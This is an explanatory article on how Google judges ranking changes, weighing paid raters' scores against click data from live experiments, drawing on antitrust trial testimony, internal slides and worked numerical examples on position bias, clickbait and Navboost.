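# When clicks and human raters disagree about search quality

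## How a search engine decides whether a change is an improvement

A web search engine finds pages that match the words a person types and puts them in order. Search companies revise this order, called the ranking, all the time. In *Search evaluation at Google* (2008), Scott Huffman, who then led search evaluation at the company, reported that Google made more than 450 improvements to its search engine in 2007. Google launched 4,781 changes in 2023, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. Huffman wrote that any change to the ranking makes many searches better and some worse, so the company needs a way to add up the gains and losses.

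Search companies use two kinds of evidence to decide whether a change is an improvement. Paid raters score search results using written guidelines. Live experiments show the change to a small share of real users and compare their behaviour, above all their clicks, with that of a control group. Google, Microsoft's Bing, Yahoo and the Chinese search engine Baidu have all used both. When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the company has to decide which to trust before releasing the change. The makers of chat models now face a similar decision, because they collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and also pay people to judge replies.

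Google's procedure is unusually well documented because the company had to explain it in court. On October 18, 2023, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in the antitrust case that the U.S. government and a group of states had brought against the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records his description, under cross-examination by a government lawyer, of the tests that an engineer's idea has to pass.

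### The query set

The engineer begins with a query set, a sample of the searches that people send to Google. Nayak's example has 15,000 queries. Raters have already scored the results that Google returns for them, so the set starts with a known total score. The engineer then runs the same queries through the altered ranking and gets a new list of results for each.

Most of the pages on the new lists already have ratings. Many changes only reorder results and need no new ratings. When a change brings up pages that raters have not seen for that query, Google sends those pages out for rating. The engineer can then compare the total score for the new lists with the score for the old ones.

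This is cheap and fast, and it needs little or no approval. The judge, Amit Mehta, asked what the figure 616,386 on one of Google's charts referred to, and Nayak answered that it was the number of individual experiments, most of which required very little new work by raters. Google's published totals of "search quality tests" are similar in size and are probably also counts of experiments, so they probably don't represent hundreds of thousands of new rating jobs.

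The choice of sample queries can reverse the verdict on a change, even before clicks are compared with raters' judgments. Huffman gave the example of an imaginary engineer who wants to move a page up three places whenever its title starts with the letter T, and who brings a handful of searches that the trick does improve. A representative sample would immediately make the flaw obvious. In a real case, Google tested a proposal to treat more words as synonyms, and the change looked quite positive on a plain sample of the affected queries. The team then weighted the queries by how much the change was likely to matter to users, so that new results in the top three places counted for more than a swap between places nine and ten. The weighted sample showed that the change went much too far. In Chinese, it had made "small" a synonym of "big".

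### The raters and their guidelines

Google has about 16,000 raters, all of whom work for outside vendors. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, gives the company's own breakdown from 2023: roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Each rater represents people who share the rater's language and location. Raters must read the guidelines and take a test on them before starting.

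Google published the full guidelines in November 2015. Copies had leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and Google had released a 43-page abridgement in 2013. The current edition, dated September 11, 2025, has 182 pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reported that this edition added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows with its results.

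Rijo describes two separate scores that a rater gives. For the first, which rates the page itself, the rater asks what the page is for and gives the lowest grade if the purpose is deceptive or harmful. Otherwise the rater grades the page from Lowest to Highest, based on its main content, the reputation of the site and its authors, and their experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Pages on health, safety, money or civic matters get the closest scrutiny. The second score, called Needs Met, rates how well the page fits the query, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, so even an excellent page fails if it answers a question the searcher did not ask.

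To judge that fit, a rater has to guess what a stranger wanted. Huffman gave the example of the query "olympics", which could come from someone looking for news, medal counts, history or the organisers' home page. The government's lawyer pressed Nayak on the same problem, arguing that a person who has already hung a 500-pound picture brings that experience to the search results, while a rater may have none. Nayak agreed, but said Google asks raters to put themselves in the place of the typical user, who has probably never hung such a picture either and may want the basic steps. He also conceded that every user has an intent "which you can only hope to guess".

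No single rating moves a page up or down, and Google has said more than once that ratings do not directly influence ranking, for instance when it announced that year's revision of the guidelines (Google, 2023). But Nayak agreed in court that Google sometimes uses rated documents to train its ranking models. Raters therefore help train some of the systems they later evaluate, and a model trained on their ratings has an advantage when it is tested against those ratings. Live experiments, which measure clicks, are not wholly independent tests either, because Google's three main deep learning models for ranking were trained partly on click and query data.

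### IS and page quality

Google turns the ratings into a score called IS, for information satisfaction. Nayak explained in his direct testimony (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023) that Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into one score for the whole set, on a scale from 0 to 100. IS mainly reflects whether the results are relevant to the query and whether they come from reliable sources.

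Alongside IS, Google keeps a separate metric for page quality, which measures only reliability. The search team sets yearly goals for both. The separate metric is useful because a combined score like IS can rise even when reliability falls. For example, a change might bring up pages that answer queries more directly but come from less trustworthy sites. If the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in reliability, IS goes up, but reviewers can still see the loss because page quality goes down.

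When asked what a point of IS is worth, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index completely would lower IS by roughly half a point. Few ranking changes are that drastic, so a typical change presumably moves the score by a small fraction of a point, and engineers need a way to tell such a movement from chance.

Research on search evaluation usually handles this with a t-test over the scores of single queries, according to Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in a Measure?*, a paper on measurement at Microsoft. In its paired form the test takes, for each query, the new score minus the old one. If the average of these differences is *m*, their standard deviation is *s* and the number of queries is *n*, then

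t = m / (s / √n)

and a large *t*, in either direction, means that chance is a poor explanation. With 15,000 queries the square root is about 122, so the uncertainty in the average is less than a hundredth of the typical spread between queries. That is how a team can hope to detect a change far smaller than the loss of Wikipedia. Google may use a more elaborate test, but the arithmetic of large samples is the same.

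Even a score this precise may not measure the right thing. Thomas and colleagues warn that "choosing a metric locks in one's definition of a good system". Google's definition is the guidelines, which Nayak called the product specification for search. A rise in IS means that, as far as raters can judge, the results have come closer to what Google has decided search should be.

### Side-by-sides

For a closer look, Google can run a side-by-side comparison. Raters see two sets of results for the same query, one from the current ranking and one with the change, and say which they prefer and why. Because they compare whole lists, they should notice problems that scores on single pages can miss, such as five good results that repeat each other.

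Side-by-sides are slower than tests on the query set, because someone has to look at every new pair of lists, while the query set can mostly reuse old ratings. Nayak gave this as the reason Google runs many fewer side-by-sides. In 2023 it ran 124,942 of them, against 719,326 search quality tests. Google also used side-by-sides to test AI Overviews before launch, although the method was built for plain lists of links.

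### What a live experiment records

Raters work on a sample of queries and have no stake in the answers, whereas a live experiment involves people searching for something they want. Google turns the change on for a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares them with a control group without it. Google describes a very long list of measurements, including what people click, how many searches they make, whether they abandon a search and how long they take to click a result.

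User behavior doesn't directly show satisfaction, so analysts have to interpret it. A click alone shows that the listing looked promising. A long click, after which the user stays on the page rather than soon returning to the results, is better evidence that the page was good. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* uses much the same idea, defining a "quality click" as one that the user does not quickly undo by going back. A reformulated query, where the user rewords the search, suggests that the first attempt failed. An abandoned search, with no click, is harder to interpret because the user may have given up or found the answer on the results page.

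Some evidence suggests that these readings are right on average. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by McDuff and others, who recorded people searching and ran facial expression recognition on the recordings. More long clicks correlated with expressions of happiness, and reformulated queries correlated with expressions of anger. These correlations are across many searches, so a single click can still be misread.

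Live experiments also carry more risk than a rerun of the query set, because a bad idea affects real users. Nayak told the judge that live experiments need more approvals. Experiments can also interfere with one another. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, over 800 of them active in June 2025. Gary Illyes of Google said on a company podcast that engineers often have to roll experiments back because two of them "interact very badly with each other", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024).

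### Position bias

A more basic defect of clicks is position bias, the tendency of users to click higher results partly because they are higher. People read a results page from the top and many stop early, so the fifth result can get fewer clicks than the first even if it is no worse.

The standard simple model splits a click into two events. The user has to look at the result, and the result, once seen, has to attract the click:

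chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the result × chance that it attracts a click once seen

In this model, the chance that a user looks at a result depends only on its position, and the chance that they click after looking depends only on the result and the query. Suppose that users look at the top position 90% of the time and at a lower one 40% of the time. Result X is at the top, and 30% of the users who see it click on it. Result Y is in the lower position, and 60% of the users who see it click on it. X then gets a click in 27% of searches (0.9 × 0.3) and Y in 24% (0.4 × 0.6). X looks slightly better on raw clicks, although users who see Y are twice as likely to click on it.

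Suppose the engineer now swaps X and Y in a live experiment. Y, at the top, gets a click in 54% of searches, and X, below it, gets one in 12%. That makes 0.66 clicks per search in the experimental group, against 0.51 in the control group. Comparing the two groups gives the right answer, unlike comparing results within one page, because users in both groups look at the positions in the same way. Position bias therefore does the most harm when a company treats click counts from its ordinary logs as votes for particular pages.

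The model can also be used to correct click rates for position. If Google shows the same result at different positions to randomly chosen users, its attractiveness stays the same, so the ratio between its click rates equals the ratio between the chances that users look at those positions. In the example, users click X 27% of the time at the top and 12% lower down. That ratio is 2.25, the same as the ratio between the 90% and 40% chances that users look at those positions. Dividing each result's click rate by the chance that users look at its position then gives its attractiveness.

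Someone who finds the answer in the first result has no reason to read the second, so the chance that a user looks at a position depends on the results above it. Correcting for position also doesn't change the fact that users choose what to click from the title and the snippet of text beneath it, before they have opened the page.

### The launch review

The results of all these tests go to the launch review, where Google decides whether to release the change to everyone. Google says that experienced engineers and data scientists examine the data with legal and privacy experts, and that it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people.

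Google's public description does not mention the resources needed to run a change, but Nayak's testimony shows that they matter in several ways. Latency, the time a user waits, sets a hard limit. Google has a fraction of a second to answer and cannot examine millions of matching pages, so each stage passes a smaller set to the next. Computing capacity is also limited, which is partly why Google applies RankBrain, a computationally demanding deep learning system introduced in 2015, only to the last 20 or 30 results. Before 2015, complexity also mattered a great deal. Google's engineers wrote their ranking functions largely by hand, as a matter of principle, because they wanted to be able to find out why a search had gone wrong. They would have discounted a gain in quality scores if it came from a system that nobody could understand.

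Google made one change in 2017 almost entirely to reduce data processing. It wanted to keep 13 months of records instead of 18 for Navboost, a ranking signal built from past clicks. Engineers tested the cut on random traffic, in a side-by-side comparison, and in a live experiment that mixed the results of both versions into one list. They found no meaningful change in search quality, so Google launched it. By Nayak's estimate, this left about a third less data to process, and faster processing lets engineers try more ideas. The launch is slightly at odds with Google's statement that every launch has to make things better for people, since the raters and the live experiment only had to show that nothing had got worse.

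Google has published yearly totals for the whole process from time to time. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, from April 2017, reports an early set, and *Google leak*, by the search consultancy Resoneo, quotes the figures for 2022.

| Year | Search quality tests | Side-by-sides | Live experiments | Launches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
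| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 9,800 | 1,653 | Search Engine Land |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 148,038 | 13,280 | – | Resoneo |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 | Google |

In November 2026, Google's page still showed the 2023 totals. That month, the company opened a new hub for its ranking documentation and again cited rigorous testing among its principles, according to *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026).

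For every launch in 2023, Google ran about 150 search quality tests, 26 side-by-sides and between three and four live experiments. These ratios are not success rates, since an engineer may test dozens of versions of one idea, but they do show that Google does most of its filtering with raters, who score most ideas long before a user sees them. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of rater tests of both kinds fell by 15 to 20 percent while the number of live experiments rose by 27 percent, though two years are too few to establish a trend.

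Google says its reviewers look at the data from all the experiments, but its page gives no rule for a change that raters like and users don't click on. In court, Nayak agreed that IS is the company's primary top-level measure of quality, which gives raters' judgments priority over clicks, at least officially.

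## Clickbait and spam at Google, where better pages drew fewer clicks

Google ranks raters' judgments above clicks because, by its own account, clicks can favor low-quality pages. Pandu Nayak explained this under oath on October 18, 2023, in testimony recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023). Google's lawyer asked him why the company runs so many human rater tests when it can already measure live traffic. Nayak said live traffic was helpful but could be "extremely misleading", particularly on page quality. His example was clickbait, a low-quality page whose headline makes people curious. If Google just followed its live experiments, he said, it would probably promote such pages, so it does not use those experiments as its top-line metric.

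The lawyer then asked how page quality relates to clicks. Nayak answered that, in aggregate, page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". Whenever Google improves page quality "on the margins", he said, its live experiments "come out not so great". He gave no figure for the effect but attributed part of it to clickbait. When Google demotes a clickbait page, some users still go looking for it, and the experiment records a loss even though he considered the change good.

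### How a better page loses clicks

Users choose results by their titles and snippets, so a publisher can win clicks with a title that promises more than the page delivers. The simple click model accounts for a result's position and the attractiveness of its listing, but not the reliability of the page. Raters, however, judge the page and the reputation of the people behind it. If a ranking change moves a sound page with a plain title above a weak page with an enticing title, clicks can fall while ratings rise.

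In an invented example, someone searches for "is coffee bad for the heart" and gets two results, a clickbait page titled "Doctors beg you to stop drinking this" and a plainly titled page from a heart charity. Users look at the upper position 90% of the time and the lower one 40% of the time. Among users who see each listing, 50% click on the clickbait page and 20% click on the charity's page. Raters give the clickbait page 20 points out of 100 and the charity's page 80, and the score for the query counts the upper result twice as heavily as the lower one.

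| Invented example, per 100 searches | Clicks on clickbait | Clicks on charity's page | All clicks | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking, clickbait first | 45 | 8 | 53 | 40 |
| New ranking, charity first | 20 | 18 | 38 | 60 |

Raters score the new ranking 20 points higher, but it loses more than a quarter of the clicks. The charity's page gains 10 clicks, while the clickbait page loses 25. The clickbait page still gets slightly more clicks than the page above it, because users who notice it want to open it. An analyst who looked only at total clicks would reject the change.

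Interleaving has the same problem. When Google mixes the old and new rankings into one list, clicks on the clickbait page will tend to count in favour of the old ranking, because it placed that page higher.

Counting only long clicks may help. Suppose 80% of the clicks on the charity's page are long. If only 10% of the clicks on the clickbait page are long, because most visitors recognize it as clickbait at once, long clicks rise from 10.9 to 16.4 per 100 searches, and the result of the live experiment matches the raters' judgment. But if the clickbait page is absorbing and 60% of its clicks are long, long clicks fall from 33.4 to 26.4, and the result contradicts the raters again. With these numbers, it contradicts them whenever more than 32% of the clicks on the clickbait page are long.

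Long clicks can therefore help detect pages that disappoint readers, but they are much worse for detecting pages that mislead them, because someone who believes a false story about coffee has no reason to return to the results. This may be why Nayak connected the problem with page quality, which measures reliability, rather than with search quality in general.

### Why small improvements can cost clicks

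Nayak's claim, which he qualified with "on the margins," is about small changes to a ranking that already works fairly well, not about bad pages getting more clicks in general. He added that he thinks page quality is good in the long term, a belief Google has tried to check against how much people use search. If Google filled its results with junk, people would presumably click less and eventually go elsewhere.

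One possible explanation is that Google's ranking already uses clicks. *Unified Click Prediction* (2023), an internal Google presentation that became public during the trial, says that reliance on clicks in ranking had steadily increased over the previous decade. Once a company has tuned its ranking partly for clicks, it has already made many of the easy gains in clicks, so a change made for another reason, such as reliability, is more likely to lose clicks than to gain them.

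Selection could add to the effect. A page can reach the top results because it is reliable or because people like to click on it, and pages that are neither reliable nor clickable rarely get there. The less reliable pages in the top results will therefore tend to be the more clickable ones, even if reliability and clickability are unrelated across the whole web. Nayak offered neither explanation, but both would produce a slight negative correlation among the pages that compete for the top places, and both fit his view that quality is good for search as a whole.

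### Spam that users click on

Matt Cutts, who led Google's webspam team, had described a similar pattern in a 2014 video for site owners, summarised in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Cutts* (2014). He outlined the familiar sequence of raters' scores, a live experiment and a final launch review. He said that more clicks typically mean better results, but that spam, meaning pages that use tricks to rank highly, is an exception because results that contain it tend to attract more clicks.

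In the video, which Search Engine Watch quoted at length, Cutts said that when new results get more clicks in a live experiment, Google tends to conclude that they "might be a little bit better". Google is therefore cautious about interpreting clicks even in the normal case.

Click data can be misleading for changes that target spam. When the team removes spam that people had been clicking on, clicks fall, and users appear to dislike the new algorithm. Search Engine Watch took Cutts to mean that Google's own webspam staff click on spam to study it, which is probably a misreading. He went on to say that the team is not surprised when users continue to click on spam, and a few employees could hardly change the result of an experiment on Google's traffic.

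Cutts said the team responds by using raters with expertise in spam and paying special attention to countries where spam is more common. It also treats the metrics with caution, since "nothing replaces your judgment, and the judgment of the quality launch committee". He seems to have meant raters' scores as well as clicks, so the committee does not simply rely on one metric over the other. He added that by the time a change reaches the committee, people normally have a good idea of its strengths and weaknesses.

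Spam is easier to judge than clickbait. Once reviewers agree that a page is spam, they know why the clicks fell and can ignore the loss. Clickbait is harder to tell from a lively headline on a decent page, so reviewers have to decide whether users lost anything they had good reason to want.

### Noise and bias in live experiments

*Ranking for Research*, a Google presentation for research staff working to improve search, also warned about live experiments. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* dates it to November 16, 2018. One slide lists known shortcomings of evaluation with live traffic: the association between observed user behaviour and the quality of results is "tenuous", Google needs a lot of traffic to draw conclusions, and individual examples are difficult to interpret.

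The slide and Nayak's testimony describe different problems. The slide describes a tenuous, or weak, association, so the problem is mainly noise, which a larger experiment would reduce. Nayak made a related point about rare queries, which get so few clicks that noise becomes significant. But the anticorrelation he described is a bias, and a larger experiment would not remove it.

In the coffee example, the new ranking loses 0.15 clicks per search. With 100 searches in each group, that loss is about 1.9 standard errors, and a careful analyst might attribute it to chance. With 10,000 searches in each group, it is about 19 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The larger experiment measures the loss of clicks more precisely but doesn't show that the top page is now the better one, so the extra traffic would make the analyst more confident in a wrong decision.

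The slide is better evidence than the testimony in one respect, because Google wrote it for its own staff almost two years before the government sued in October 2020. Even so, it was not entirely candid. The same presentation reminds staff that Google is often sued and that emails involving people in search are likely to be retained for lawsuits. It also tells them to discuss the use of clicks in search only with people who need to know, and calls Google's public position on the subject "debatable".

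The abridged public copy leaves out the slides just before the one on live traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google also listed the shortcomings of raters' scores. But Google had reservations about metrics in general. An earlier slide lists 18 aspects of search quality, including relevance, page quality, spam and privacy, and notes that capturing everything in a metric is tough. One part of the talk was headed "Great search, not great metrics".

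### Which signal decided

When raters and clicks disagreed about page quality or spam, Google trusted the raters. Rater scores were the main metric, live experiments were a secondary check, and people at the launch review made the final decision. Cutts's video, the 2018 slide and Nayak's testimony are consistent with this, although the slide supports only the point that Google distrusted live experiments.

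Nayak was still making the case against clicks in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes on his call with an expert witness, consultants and lawyers from the firm that defended Google at trial. According to the notes, Google does not simply try to predict what people will click, because clicks are easy to manipulate and more clicks do not reliably mean a better experience for the user. He was talking about how Google builds its ranking, not how it approves launches, but both reasons apply to launches too. Manipulation is a different problem from clickbait, because a site owner who pays for fake clicks does not have to tempt real users.

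The testimony implies that Google has acted on this view. If live experiments come out badly whenever page quality improves, Google could hardly have met its yearly page quality goals without launching some changes that did badly with users. The testimony does not include how many other changes Google dropped because they reduced clicks too much, or how large a loss Google would accept in a launch review.

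All of this evidence comes from Google, and some of it served the company's interests. Nayak was a witness for the defence. The government argued that the scale of Google's user data gave it an advantage rivals could not match, so testimony that clicks were a flawed guide to quality helped Google's case. Cutts spoke six years before the lawsuit, but his audience was site owners, and Google had good reason to discourage them from chasing clicks. The accounts came years apart and were for different audiences, so it is unlikely that Google invented the argument for the trial. But they do not independently confirm that Google follows the rule consistently.

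The rule also can't be checked against a real case, because neither Nayak, in his direct testimony, nor Cutts, in the remarks that Search Engine Watch quoted, named a launch that raters had favoured and clicks had opposed. The lawyers did question Nayak that day about the launch report on the 2017 cut to Navboost's data, but the report was confidential, and the tests had found no meaningful change, so the reviewers had no conflict to settle. Nayak also told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he took part in the decision to launch that change, which suggests that he knew how such decisions were made. A launch report for a disputed change would be much better evidence, because it could show how much the raters' scores rose, how far clicks fell and what the reviewers said about it.

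Google's reasoning could also excuse a change that made results worse, because it treats a fall in clicks as a possible sign of success. Raters cannot fully guard against this, because they apply Google's own definition of quality. But an analyst could test the clickbait explanation. If it is right, the lost clicks should come mainly from pages that raters graded poorly, and the pages that replaced them should keep the visitors they get. If clicks also fall on pages that raters graded highly, that is evidence against the explanation. The evidence does not always support Google's claims about fewer but better clicks. In 2026, PPC Land reported on a field experiment that found no improvement in the quality of the clicks that remain when Google shows AI Overviews.

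YouTube, which Google owns, accepted a large fall in clicks when it changed how it suggests videos. It explained in 2012 that it had designed its suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching. It changed the suggestions to favour videos that viewers actually watch. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to VideoNuze, and Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's director of engineering for search and discovery, later described the change as controversial and terrifying, but YouTube kept it. The case supports Google's distrust of raw clicks but not a switch to raters, because YouTube replaced clicks with another measure of user behaviour, the time people spent watching.

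## Navboost, a ranking signal made of clicks

Google distrusts clicks when deciding whether to launch a change but relies heavily on them when ranking pages. Its best-documented click signal is Navboost, which it has used since about 2005, perhaps earlier.

These two attitudes are less contradictory than they look. If Google launched every change that raised clicks, clicks alone would decide what launched. In ranking, clicks are only one part of a page's score, and other parts can outweigh them. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who spent many years developing Navboost, described the score to an expert witness and lawyers during the antitrust case. The US Department of Justice's notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), list its main components as topicality (how well the page matches the query), Navboost, and quality, which depends mostly on the site. A clickbait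 page can therefore gain from Navboost but lose more on quality.

### A table of queries and pages

Navboost is a lookup table that holds counts of what users did with each page for each query. Google can use it to look up the pages people clicked for a query, or the queries that led people to a page. Pandu Nayak described it this way in his January 2025 call, according to the U.S. Department of Justice notes. The table covers the most recent 13 months, down from 18 before 2017.

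Google divides the table into "slices" by location and device type. Nayak discussed an example from an August 2014 staff newsletter when he testified before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Desktop users who typed "Norton Pub" meant the publishing company, while phone users wanted a pub. In the phone data, the first and third most clicked results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which would not help someone in California much. Slicing by location helps with such local results, but each slice holds fewer clicks than the whole table, so the counts for a rare query can be very small.

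Google uses Navboost partway through the ranking process. It first retrieves tens of thousands of pages that match the query, then uses Navboost and other signals to reduce them to several hundred, which its deep learning models can reorder. Nayak disagreed with the government lawyer's suggestion that Navboost makes this cut, because many pages have no clicks and Google has to judge them by their words, links and location. Navboost also can't help a page that Google has not retrieved.

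A companion system called Glue does the same for everything on the results page that is not a web link, such as maps and images. Judge Amit Mehta's 2025 ruling, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025), describes Glue's data as a record of queries, results and user interactions, including clicks and hovers. Glue is one of several signals Google uses to arrange the page. Phone users who search for "Bank of America", for example, tend to want a map of branches and cash machines, while desktop users want the home page. Nayak thought a mistake in the arrangement would do users little harm, since they could scroll down to what they wanted.

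### The "currency conversion" problem

An early Google signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. This made the signal vulnerable to position bias, which Nayak illustrated in his 2025 call with the query "currency conversion". The first result may be reasonable but no better than the second, and it still gets more clicks because it is first. If the ranking counts those clicks in the page's favor, the page stays on top and gets more of them. A Google engineer later built a version of the signal that accounted for position.

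Suppose converter A, in first place, gets 27 clicks in 100 searches and converter B, in second place, gets 16. A signal that isn't corrected for position keeps A on top indefinitely. But if users look at the second position less than half as often as the first, B is the more attractive result, and a corrected signal moves it up.

The notes do not give Google's formula. Any correction for position depends on a good estimate of how often users look at each position. Average click rates are a poor guide because the first result is usually also the most relevant, so an engineer who relied on them would correct too much and penalize good pages for being first. It is better to compare clicks on the same page in different positions, which is possible only if the ranking sometimes moves pages.

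### What counts as a good click

Kim's notes list clicks, links from other pages and the words on the page as the three basic signals that Google combines into topicality. Historically, the click signal measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results.

Academic research had given this measure some support. Fox and colleagues (2005) found that what people did while searching was associated with their own ratings of how satisfied they were. Kim and colleagues (2014) found that the amount of time on a page that indicates satisfaction depends on the page's topic, length and reading difficulty, so a single cut-off time for all pages will misclassify many clicks.

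Google's engineers seem to have reached a similar view. Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google for more than 17 years, testified in September 2023 that the length of a click is only weakly correlated with the relevance of a result. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7* (2023), he gives the example of someone who looks up a telephone number, finds it at once and comes back happy. A video can produce a long click just because the presenter spends minutes asking viewers to subscribe. People who open several results in separate tabs also complicate the measurement. Lehman still thought that long clicks were typically better than short ones, but he called click duration a "pretty noisy signal" and said that its precise definition had changed a lot over the years.

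Google therefore does not have to treat every click as a sign of a good result. Lehman explained why in *Logging & Ranking*, a 2020 presentation for the Google team that records user activity. Engineers start with a small amount of data in which they already know what is good and bad, such as raters' scores. They look at how users behaved with the good and bad results, then search for the same patterns in the rest of the logs. For example, if a user clicks on three results, all three are likely to be bad, because the query was probably a hard one. The challenge is to work out which of the three was the most promising.

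This qualifies the idea that Google ranks by clicks, because raters have helped determine what a click means before it affects the ranking. But the method is statistical, and a pattern that holds on average can fail on the pages that cause the most trouble. If users behave much the same on absorbing clickbait as on a good article, Google can't use the logs to tell the two apart.

Google has also tried to design results pages that produce more informative clicks. Its 2017 slides *Google is magical*, also written by Lehman, describe the ten links as an implicit question to the user, "Which result is best?" Titles and snippets supply the background, and the click is the answer. By contrast, the slides say, a tap on a button labelled "More about Flea" is hard to interpret because users cannot know what they will get. Lehman made the same point in court with the extreme case of a page of ten results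 with no descriptions, where clicks would be random and meaningless.

Documentation for Google's internal programming interfaces, leaked in 2024, included fields for good clicks, bad clicks and last longest clicks. "Last longest" apparently refers to the final result on which a user stayed longest. The field names are consistent with the testimony, since they indicate that Google distinguished between kinds of click. They do not show how much each kind matters, or whether Google still used a given field when the documents leaked.

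Kim's notes explain why the weights are missing. For most signals, engineers put the data through a curve, often an S-shaped one called a sigmoid, and choose the threshold at which it rises. According to the US Department of Justice, the leaked documents do not contain these curves and thresholds. Suppose that *x* is the share of a page's clicks that are long, *m* is the threshold, and the strength of the signal is

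strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − m)))

If 60% of a page's clicks are long, a threshold of 0.5 gives a strength of 0.73, while a threshold of 0.8 gives only 0.12. The same documented field could therefore have a large effect on a page or almost none, even before Google weights the signal against others.

### Predict, boost, patch

Lehman made the case for clicks most fully in his slides *Unified Click Prediction*, which appear in the trial record with an email of June 2016. He began with the objection that a search engine that showed people what they wanted to click would promote clickbait, pornography and genuinely appealing results that had nothing to do with the query, and would demote official pages. He compared relying on clicks to cheating by memorizing the material instead of understanding it.

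But he thought that showing people what they wanted to click was close to Google's real goal, and Google could do it extremely well because its logs contained trillions of examples. The strategy in the Google slides was to predict which results users will click, boost those results, then patch up the problems with page quality, relevance and so on. In his speaker notes, he wrote more bluntly, "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it."

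Lehman added that Google had done this for years and that it was not a radical idea. He wanted to change how the work was organized. Several teams had separately built systems that estimated what users would click if they had a fair opportunity, and he thought the teams should recognize that they were solving the same problem.

Under his plan, the engineers working on click prediction would train a system on past behaviour and test it on what users did next. Google gets about a billion new examples a day, so the test would be precise even in smaller countries. The engineers would only have to check whether their predictions were better than the existing ones. Because the test always uses new searches, systems that keep up with events would also score better. Google would use raters later, when it tested the search engine as a whole.

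The plan gives engineers a clear target they can measure every day, but it does not resolve the conflict between clicks and quality. Lehman acknowledged that it largely pushed the balancing of different metrics "downstream". It therefore works only if Google notices what needs patching. For example, one team could improve its predictions by learning exactly how tempting each clickbait headline was, and count that as progress, while another team had to find a way to keep those pages out of the top results.

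The slides are a proposal, so they don't show that Google combined its systems as Lehman wanted. They are better evidence of what Google had already been doing for years, because he was writing for colleagues who would have known if he was wrong.

### A million ratings and 100 billion clicks

Lehman illustrated the value of clicks with the abbreviation "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine). Click data showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" in the title too low for queries that began with "dr". Someone who types "dr" and a surname may be looking for a vet, but a ranking system would not treat "dvm" as a match for "dr" without information linking the two.

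The 15,000 queries Google used for raters' scores included only a couple of examples relevant to this small problem, while the click data had about a million. Lehman estimated that Google had roughly that many human ratings for all of search.

He put the totals at about a million ratings and about 100 billion clicks. The "dvm" examples therefore made up about one click in 100,000. If the ratings had covered the same mix of searches, only about ten would have involved the pattern. Ten examples might persuade an engineer who was already looking for it, but a machine learning system would have trouble distinguishing it from the many coincidences in the data.

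The government's lawyer suggested that this made IS an incomplete measure of search quality, and pointed to a slide on which Lehman had represented the ratings with a blurred picture. Lehman rejected that reading and told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that he had been comparing two sources from which a system could learn about language and the world, not two ways of judging results. His example was that a page about a kitten may be a good result for a query about a cat. A search engine can learn this from clicks because many people have searched for one word and clicked on a page with the other. He considered IS imperfect but still the best single metric Google had, and probably a better guide to quality than live experiments.

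His answer is persuasive, because learning and judging need very different data. To judge a change, Google needs an accurate average over a sample of queries, which 15,000 queries can provide. To learn that "dvm" goes with "dr", it needs many examples of that pair, and of every other pair it has to learn. Lehman wrote that a million ratings were more than enough to tune the curves in Google's ranking formula, which have a limited number of values for engineers to set. But a million ratings were far too few for Google to learn all the associations that users know.

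Google's competitors want its data because of the same arithmetic. Mehta found that the 13 months of data behind Navboost equal more than 17 years of what Bing receives, so Google collects about 16 times as much over the same period. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share search data with competitors, although he narrowed the amount and types (Fortune, 2025). Google has appealed. In May 2026 Mehta declined to pause the order because any sharing was still months away (MLex, 2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

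### Models trained on clicks and tuned on ratings

Navboost can only store what users have done with a particular query and page, but Google's deep learning models can apply what they learn from one search to another that nobody has typed before. Google trains at least two of these models, RankBrain and RankEmbed BERT, on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes them on raters' scores. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller and usually better set of examples, so that it keeps most of what it has learned but changes its answers where they conflict with the new examples.

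RankEmbed shows how this can work. It turns the query and each page into a list of numbers, then multiplies the query's list by the page's list item by item and adds up the products. A higher total means a better match. Suppose a query becomes (0.8, 0.6), one page becomes (0.6, 0.8) and another becomes (1, 0), though real lists are much longer. The first page scores 0.96 and the second 0.8, so the first ranks higher. Training on clicks would adjust the numbers so that the pages people chose for a query score highly, and fine-tuning could then lower the score of a page that people clicked but raters considered poor.

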